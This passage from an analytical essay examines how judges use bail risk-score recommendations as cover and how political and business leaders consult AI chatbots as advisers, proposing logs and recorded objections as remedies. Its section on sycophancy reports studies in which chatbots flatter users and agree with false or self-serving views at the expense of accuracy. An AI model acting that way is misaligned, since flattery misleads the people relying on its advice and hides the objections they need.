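Kentucky gave the same recommendation to everyone with the same score, but white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. In the 2024 version, Albright found that lenient decisions rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants who were eligible for the recommendation and 9.4 points for eligible Black defendants. Judges had been about equally lenient towards both groups before the law. Afterwards, they departed from the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same scores.

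In Albright's slides on the study, 46 per cent of white defendants and 36.7 per cent of Black defendants received lenient decisions after the law, a gap of 9.3 percentage points. If judges had always followed the recommendation, a gap of 3.3 points would have remained, because Black defendants had higher risk scores on average.

Most of the racial difference arose between judges. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. When Albright let the response to the law vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by 75 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

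In an invented example, one judge becomes 18 points more lenient towards all defendants and another becomes 5 points more lenient. If the first judge sees 90 per cent of the state's white defendants but only 40 per cent of its Black ones, and the second sees the rest, leniency rises by 16.7 points for white defendants and 10.2 for Black ones. Black defendants across the state gain less even though neither judge has treated similar people differently.

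Albright considered whether judges' experience, their elections or local crime could explain the pattern. She suggests that a recommendation may provide less cover in counties with more Black defendants. If so, the protection judges get from a recommendation depends on who is watching, so a uniform rule can widen a racial gap. The evidence is only suggestive, since these counties differ from others in many ways. She left the analysis by race out of the 2025 version.

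### Judges who cite scores selectively

Court records show what judges decided but not how they justified it. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in different parts of the United States between July 2022 and July 2023. They made up 44 per cent of the judges assigned to bail hearings in those courts. Esthappan also observed 50 hours of bail hearings in one of the courts.

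Judges there often began by announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided their decisions. They then cited scores that helped them and set aside scores that did not, typically by saying "despite the" score and adding a brief moral judgement of the case. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Garcia, dismissed the high score of a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, because it reflected a long criminal history. At a hearing Esthappan watched, she also overrode a low score and jailed a defendant whose gun had an extended magazine. Both decisions may have been sensible, since her court's algorithm took no account of weapons. But if a judge mentions the score only when she agrees with it, the score lends authority to her decision without affecting it, which is substantiating use.

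Several judges spoke openly about blame. One said her "worst nightmare" was releasing someone who then hurt a person. Judges in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid decisions that would put them in it the next day. Another judge, Hall, admitted that he sometimes cited the score to justify a decision the victim opposed. If a victim wanted someone locked up, he could say he was guided by the law and the score.

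Esthappan concludes that judges used scores mainly to justify punitive decisions. In Hall's example, however, the score helped him resist a demand for jail. Esthappan also reports that judges faced no political consequences for being harsher than the score suggested, so they had little need of political cover for harsh decisions. They might still have wanted a score to satisfy lawyers, since the law requires the least restrictive conditions. On the question of blame, the interviews fit Albright's account well, because leniency is the dangerous choice for a judge and therefore the one for which protection is most useful.

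The interviews also support the rival explanation that judges use risk scores to save effort. A judge called Brown said that when he had time, he examined why a defendant's score was high, but that the number was most useful when he had just run into court and had not read the file. He appears to have used the information in the score to make decisions, although he gave that information little scrutiny.

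Esthappan relied mainly on judges' own accounts and did not measure how scores affected their decisions. Because people seldom admit to seeking cover, Hall's remark is more credible than a denial would be, but one judge's admission does not show how common the practice is.

*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) studied judges in Pennsylvania who did not use a sentencing algorithm, more for organisational reasons than because they distrusted algorithms. Counties had different customs about pre-sentence reports, the state's sentencing commission had altered the algorithm after years of resistance, and judges were poorly informed about it. An algorithm that few people know about can provide little cover, because a judge has nothing to gain from citing it or to lose from ignoring it.

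### Whether algorithmic advice protects a judge in public

Judges may wrongly believe that following an algorithm protects them from blame. In the Zurich laboratory game described earlier, players who left the choice to a die received less punishment for an unfair outcome than those who chose it themselves. Following an algorithm might similarly reduce the blame on a judge, but the judge still makes the decision, while the players who used the die had given it up.

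In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decisions were made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. People generally consider machine decisions less fair than those of human judges. Giving a human the final say eliminated this gap, even if that person barely scrutinised the recommendation.

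The public seems not to penalise a superficial review, which helps a judge who wants to follow an algorithm without much thought. But closing the gap in perceived fairness only makes a judge who uses an algorithm look as fair as one who decides alone. It is not evidence that consulting an algorithm makes a judge look fairer, as it would have to do to add legitimacy.

The gap closed completely for white and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. This is compatible with Albright's suggestion that recommendations provide less cover in some counties than in others, since a judge whose voters distrust algorithms has less to gain from following one.

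However, Chen and colleagues measured fairness, while cover concerns blame. A voter may consider a procedure fair and still want the judge removed after a released defendant kills someone. The experiment on advice outlined earlier could measure cover in a bail case by describing a release that ended badly and varying whether the algorithm had recommended release, recommended jail or played no part. Albright's explanation depends on how much blame a recommendation to release removes, because judges never received a recommendation to jail under Kentucky's law.

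### Advice that matters because it protects

In most of the earlier cases, decision-makers who wanted cover had already chosen a course, and the advice did not change it. If Albright is right, Kentucky's judges changed their decisions to get cover, because the recommendation protected only judges who followed it. A minister or board can often choose an adviser who agrees with them, but these judges could not choose their algorithm or the cut-off set by law.

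This makes symbolic use harder to distinguish from instrumental use. A change of plan after advice normally suggests that the decision-maker valued its content. A judge who releases someone because the legislature will share the blame has also changed her plan, but she may have learned nothing from the recommendation and may still think it wrong. Observers who saw only her decisions would think the evidence had persuaded her.

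Using algorithmic advice as cover also gives power to whoever writes the recommendation. Kentucky's algorithm ranked defendants by risk but could not determine how many of them should go free. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4. It set the cutoff at 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail. Judges followed the recommendations only in part, and the change may not have lasted. Esthappan cites a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, which found that Kentucky judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when officials' early support for the policy faded.

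The same wish for protection could just as easily lead judges to detain more people. Albright cites research by Hausman on immigration detention in the United States, where release rates fell by half after the authorities stopped recommending release. The risk predictions changed at the same time, so the recommendations may not account for the whole fall. A legislature that wanted harsher bail could keep Kentucky's scores but recommend release only for defendants who score below 2 points. A judge who released anyone with a higher score would then have less cover than before.

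## AI advisers that challenge leaders

A president or chief executive can usually choose which AI system to consult, unlike Kentucky's judges, who could not choose the algorithm that advised them. The leader also decides what to ask the system and whether anyone else sees the answer. Besides scoring risks, a chatbot can read a whole plan, comment on it and help carry it out.

### The proposal

An AI system that simply obeys a powerful person may help carry out that person's mistakes. A minister with a bad plan has traditionally needed officials to put it into effect, and some of them might have raised doubts. An obedient system could do much of that work without raising any. One proposal is to build systems that also improve their users' judgement by objecting when a plan looks mistaken. The leader would still make the decision, so the objections could help only if she listened to them.

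The information company Thomson Reuters argues in a blog series that executives can easily ignore a single AI-generated answer they dislike or exploit one they like. It recommends a panel of AI "personas" designed to disagree, with human leaders weighing their views and making the final decision. The abstract of *AI Is Undermining Leaders’ Judgment. Here’s What to Do About It*, a journal article listed by the business school INSEAD, recommends "intentional dissent" to protect leaders' independent judgement. AI may make dissent scarcer, according to an opinion article in the Butler Eagle, an American newspaper. Its writer had seen ChatGPT give six plausible reasons for a false claim about tennis, and imagined a chief executive whose assistant could instantly tell her why she had been right all along.

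Leaders have a reason to adopt an AI adviser that challenges them whether they want to avoid failure or only to look open to criticism. Both kinds of leader could make the same announcement when adopting one. They should behave differently afterwards, but the evidence so far concerns ordinary chatbots, which were not designed to challenge the leaders using them.

### Private questions

Leaders can use advice symbolically only if other people know they received it. A conversation that nobody hears about cannot make a leader look competent or help her win an argument, although she may reveal it later if the answer suits her.

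In 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, admitted that he regularly consulted ChatGPT and similar tools for "another opinion". According to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*, the admission drew criticism, and his spokesperson replied that he did not give the tools sensitive information. Consulting chatbots was probably not a way to impress voters, so his use looks more like a search for advice than for legitimacy. But it is not known whether their answers ever contradicted his views or, if they did, how he responded.

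Other politicians have described similar habits. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, used ChatGPT for policy advice and to ask which podcasts he should appear on, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). Tommy Tuberville, an American senator, said he asked it about public health insurance on long drives, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026).

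*How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes unnamed officials who told Time magazine that President Trump spent hours questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, in December 2025. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok reportedly answered that many would probably celebrate. After Trump ordered the mission to seize Maduro the following month, people did celebrate in the streets. Officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

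The account shows how a leader might come to trust a chatbot whose forecast was both welcome and correct, though it does not show that the answer affected his order. The crowds' reaction was only one part of the decision, and an adviser willing to challenge him would have raised others unasked, such as who would govern afterwards. When reporters asked Trump in September 2026 how he used AI, he declined to say.

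### Public displays

In October 2026, critics said that South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, could undermine the independence of two investigative agencies by inviting their heads to a cabinet meeting. Lee replied on social media that he had checked with Google's Gemini, and shared an answer supporting his position. His office said he had used it to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions. The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions* notes that before taking office, Lee said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research.

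Lee may have learned something from Gemini in private, but publishing the answer to rebut critics was substantiating use, and it worked badly. Na Kyung-won, a member of parliament, said she had received a warning from Gemini that defending the agency chiefs' attendance on the ground of presidential authority could threaten their political neutrality. She accused Lee of framing his question to get a favourable response. Anyone can put a question to a public chatbot in different words, which a minister's opponents usually cannot do with her scientific adviser, so a chatbot's endorsement is easy to obtain and to discredit. A private system built for one leader would be harder for opponents to check.

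Albania gave an AI system, Diella, a much larger public role. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a cabinet member that would oversee public contracts. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) quotes his promise of tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Diella had begun as a chatbot that helped people use a government website. It received the title of minister of state but no staff or budget, and the government never named a person legally responsible for its decisions.

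A year later, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network concluded that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. The head of the public procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and officials had barely finished its technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Prosecutors were also investigating alleged bid-rigging at the state agency that built and ran Diella, but had no sign that anyone had used the system itself for corruption. Rama nevertheless presented Diella to the United Nations General Assembly that month as a way to make the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported.

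Diella had a large audience long before it had a defined job, which suggests it was used for legitimacy. But technology projects are often late for innocent reasons, and Rama has since made one concession to scrutiny. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he announced a second procurement system and said that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process manually, contrary to the original idea.

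Neither system challenges Rama, and the 83 AI assistants planned for Albanian members of parliament apparently will not either. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault lists their tasks as recording sessions, briefing members on what they missed, supplying knowledge of EU law and suggesting strategic responses in debates. Suggesting responses would give members better arguments for positions they already held.

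Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has launched a chatbot trained on his speeches and policies to imitate him. It speaks to the public on his behalf and does not advise him, although *PM Anwar Ibrahim Launches PMX.AI WhatsApp Chatbot* reports that he and his team will analyse the conversations to help inform policy.

### How often chatbots agree

A leader who sincerely wants criticism may not get it from an ordinary chatbot, because AI systems tend to agree with or flatter their users at the expense of accuracy, a tendency called sycophancy. According to the trade publication TechTarget, training rewards responses users like because companies can measure approval more easily than whether the advice later led to a good decision. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an excessively sycophantic update to its GPT-4o model.

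*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 leading models with human advisers. The models affirmed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. When given 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases on average.

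In one of the study's experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic version rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right than those who used a more critical one, and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic version more and rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality.

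People prefer agreeable systems even when they can compare them directly. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 American adults discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that questioned their views. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Just over 45 per cent chose one of the two less flattering systems, so there is a market for them.

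*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) comes closest to testing an adviser that challenges its user. The study compared the answers of a single model, GPT-5.4-mini, under different written instructions. In one version, the model was told to put accuracy above agreement and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence. In another, it was told to put agreement first, even at the expense of the facts. A third version had no special instructions. Naveed and Fain first asked the model factual questions and pressed it to accept wrong or alternative answers. Accuracy was 81.9 per cent with the "objective" instructions, 59.6 per cent with none and 8.7 per cent with the strongly sycophantic ones.

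Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three contested policies, including a four-day working week, with a randomly assigned version of the model. Another 198 used one for feedback on emails they had written. People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and as less trustworthy than the version with no special instructions. It did not significantly change how often they altered their opinions or how good their final emails were, but it made them more likely to lose some confidence in their opinions. That could be useful to a leader if it led her to recheck a plan, but Naveed and Fain did not follow people long enough to find out.

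*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophancy reduced trust in a very friendly chatbot because users found so much agreement inauthentic or manipulative.

None of these experiments involved heads of government or companies, and the stakes were low. TechTarget argues that senior executives already hear little disagreement. This might make them value a machine that disagrees, or make them less able to tolerate one.

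### Advice that fits what people already think

A leader could also tolerate objections but act only on those that suit her. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, call this selective adherence. In experiments in the Netherlands, they showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some participants read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert, so the researchers found no sign of automation bias, or excessive deference to machines.

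The researchers then varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants did not find that they followed advice selectively in this way. The researchers thought a recent scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm might have made officials more careful.

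The experiments are only indirect evidence of how leaders would treat objections, because following a stereotype is different from defending a plan. They do suggest that replacing a human critic with an AI would not, by itself, make people weigh criticism more fairly. The civil servants' results also suggest that officials may behave better when they expect scrutiny.

### Why adoption might be for show

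The owner of an AI adviser has more control over it than a government has over a committee of scientists. Poland's pandemic advisers could resign in public, and Ofqual could show that it had warned ministers early. An AI adviser under the leader's control could ordinarily do neither, unless someone else held its records. The owner can replace it with another model in minutes, without having to explain a dismissal.

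A leader can also alter an AI adviser's behaviour with a few lines of text. In Naveed and Fain's tests, an adviser usually resisted false claims or nearly always gave in, depending only on its instructions. Subtler instructions would be enough for a leader, who could tell the system to question costs and timetables but treat the aim of every plan as settled. It would then raise real objections, which she could publish to show how open she was, without threatening the main decision.

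A leader who wants an AI adviser's endorsement can easily ask again if it rejects her plan. The Korea Times cites the researchers Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, who note that chatbots can give different responses to identical questions. If an adviser endorses a plan half the time and each answer is independent, the chance of at least one endorsement in five attempts is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent. Real answers from one system will not be independent, but a leader can reword the question or try another company's model. A panel of disagreeing personas has the same weakness if she can publish only one persona's view.

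A leader can have an AI adviser that often objects in private but almost never in public. Its public endorsements, like those of a human adviser who always agrees, would impress only people who did not know how the leader had obtained them.

### When a leader would adopt one and listen

The earlier model of cover also works for a leader who is willing to change her mind. I use the same first set of invented numbers: a 0.3 chance of failure, 40 units of blame removed by an endorsement, 60 added by overruling a recorded objection, and a penalty of 2 for asking. The adviser endorses half her plans. If it objects, she can now switch to another plan, with a penalty of 10 for delay and embarrassment. The first case assumes that the other plan is just as likely to fail.

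If objections stay secret, the leader can ignore them without penalty. Endorsements save her an average of 6 (0.5 × 0.3 × 40). Asking uses up 2 of that, so an adviser she never listens to is still worth 4 to her.

If objections go on record, ignoring one carries an expected loss of 0.3 × 60, or 18. Changing course loses her only 10, so she would change course. She would have to do so half the time, for an average loss of 5, which leaves 6 − 5 − 2, or −1. She would be better off with no adviser, so the rule that would make her listen to one also makes her unwilling to adopt it.

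The result changes if the objections are good. Suppose she loses 100 units if a plan fails when she has asked nobody, and switching plans after an objection cuts the chance of failure from 30 to 15 per cent. Each switch then reduces her expected loss by 15 units, or 7.5 on average across all her plans, so the adviser is worth −1 + 7.5 = 6.5 units.

| | She ignores objections | She switches, but the new plan fails as often | She switches, and the new plan fails half as often |
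|---|---|---|---|
| Objections stay secret | 4 | −1 | 6.5 |
| Objections go on record | −5 | −1 | 6.5 |

She would now voluntarily adopt the adviser and heed it under either rule. Recorded advice is worth having only if switching reduces the chance of failure by more than 2 percentage points. She would heed objections that nobody else will see only if the reduction is more than 10 points, because only then does the saving exceed what she loses by switching. Recording makes the most difference between those two figures, where she would gain from a recorded adviser and listen to it but, given the choice, would prefer a secret one and ignore it.

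Cheaper advice could also turn the loss of 1 unit into a gain. A chatbot is cheaper than a committee, and if asking cost 0.5 instead of 2, a recorded adviser that improved nothing would be worth 0.5. The secret version would be worth 5.5, so a leader free to choose would still keep objections private.

### Why leaders might want real objections

Leaders are also more likely to use AI advice sincerely because they can get it easily and privately. A leader can ask a chatbot about a plan without revealing her doubts to colleagues, then drop the plan without admitting that she was persuaded to. The penalty for changing course before an announcement may be far less than 10, in which case she would secretly heed even moderately useful objections. Voters and shareholders punish failure, so she has reason to look for mistakes while they are easy to correct.

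The consultancy BCG reports that many chief executives describe using AI to test assumptions and identify risks their senior teams may be reluctant to raise. This is weak evidence of how they respond to criticism, because executives have an interest in appearing thoughtful and BCG sells advice on adopting AI. But a leader who used AI only for show would have little reason to ask it such questions in private, and Kristersson's search for another opinion also makes more sense if he wanted to hear one.

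The larger problem is that these leaders may be getting less criticism than they think. On one set of questions in Naveed and Fain's tests, the model without special instructions agreed with the user's stated view 71.7 per cent of the time, against 54.8 per cent for the objective version. A chief executive who asks an ordinary chatbot to approve her assumptions may mistake its agreement for a serious test. A challenging adviser would be most useful to someone like her, who wants objections and doesn't realise that she is missing them. A leader who wants only to appear challenged would mostly use the same system to make that appearance more convincing.

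Whether leaders adopt an AI adviser only for show probably depends on the decision as well as the leader. Leaders are likely to be most willing to listen before they have committed to a plan, on practical questions where a mistake would soon hurt them. They have less reason to listen when the damage would appear after they leave office, or when they have already promised the plan to supporters.

### Recording objections

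Disclosure is the simplest remedy, but it has to cover more than the final answer. Lee disclosed an answer, and his critics still disputed how he had asked the question. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, argues that leaders should always say where their knowledge comes from so that others can check it. She warns that the sources a chatbot lists may not be the ones that produced its answer. When she used an AI-generated image in a talk, she put her prompt and the name of the system on the slide, and she thinks leaders and experts should do the same.

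A published prompt would have let Lee's critics see whether he had framed the question unfairly, but not whether he had asked it five times. To check that, they would need a log of every question, answer and change to the system's instructions, kept by someone other than the leader.

Even a complete log would cover only the systems that somebody knew about. In 2026, a freedom-of-information request in Britain established that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business. But Narayan uses ChatGPT privately for "core research" and background information, according to Tech.eu. If ministers had to disclose every official consultation, some would probably move their real questions to personal accounts and keep the official adviser for questions they were happy to publish.

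Immediate publication could also stop a leader asking about her weakest plans, which most need criticism. An auditor or parliamentary committee could instead hold the log in confidence and release it after a fixed period or a serious failure. The leader could then think in private, while still expecting someone to find the objections if a plan went wrong. Security would justify keeping parts of the log secret for longer, provided the leader did not choose them.

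### Giving reasons for overruling the adviser

A leader should be free to reject bad objections, so a record of disagreement is unfair to her unless it includes her reasons. Requiring her to put those reasons in writing would help others judge whether she had considered an objection, and might force her to notice if she had no answer to it.

The reasons can become a formality, as "flight risk" could for Kentucky's judges. In the model, an empty reason could undo the benefit of the record. If a standard phrase cut the penalty for overruling an objection from 60 to 30, the expected penalty for ignoring an objection would be 0.3 × 30, or 9. That is less than the 10 the leader loses by changing course, so the leader would go back to ignoring objections.

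A more demanding rule would require the leader to answer the AI adviser's specific claim and say what evidence would change her mind. If the adviser warned that a programme would run out of trained staff by June, she would have to say where the staff would come from, and anyone could check in July whether she was right. Such a rule is practical only for major decisions, because an adviser that objected to everything would create too much paperwork for officials and the public would soon ignore its objections.

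### Letting someone else choose the adviser

The strongest remedy is to have someone other than the leader choose the adviser and write its instructions. A company's independent directors could select the system that reviews the chief executive's largest plans, and a parliament could give the job to its audit office. The supplier would then have less reason to please the leader. But it would still want to please whoever renewed its contract, and directors loyal to the chief executive might choose an agreeable system anyway.

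Diella's builders worked for a state agency whose managers now face corruption charges. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, told the news agency EFE that an AI is only as reliable as the people who manage it.

Outside control of an adviser also gives power to whoever holds it, as it did to Kentucky's legislature. A hostile parliament could instruct an adviser to find fault with everything a president proposed. Publishing the instructions would make this easier to detect. Giving both the leader and her opponents a say in the instructions might prevent it, though they might agree only on an adviser too cautious to be useful.

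An outside body can impose an AI adviser only on a leader who already answers to it. Directors can require one as a condition of a chief executive's job, and a legislature can require one by law. A ruler who controls the courts and parliament can refuse, or accept an adviser and change its instructions. The available remedies therefore work least well on the rulers whose mistakes may be the most dangerous for an obedient AI system to carry out.

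A body that can require an AI adviser could also test whether anyone listens to it. In a company that makes many similar decisions, such as where to open shops, the adviser could review every proposal but send its objections to managers in only half the cases, chosen at random. If managers dropped or changed plans more often when they saw the objections, the advice would be affecting decisions. Comparing how the two groups of shops performed would show whether the changes were improvements. A president facing a single decision about a war cannot run such a trial, so the evidence would have to come from companies first.
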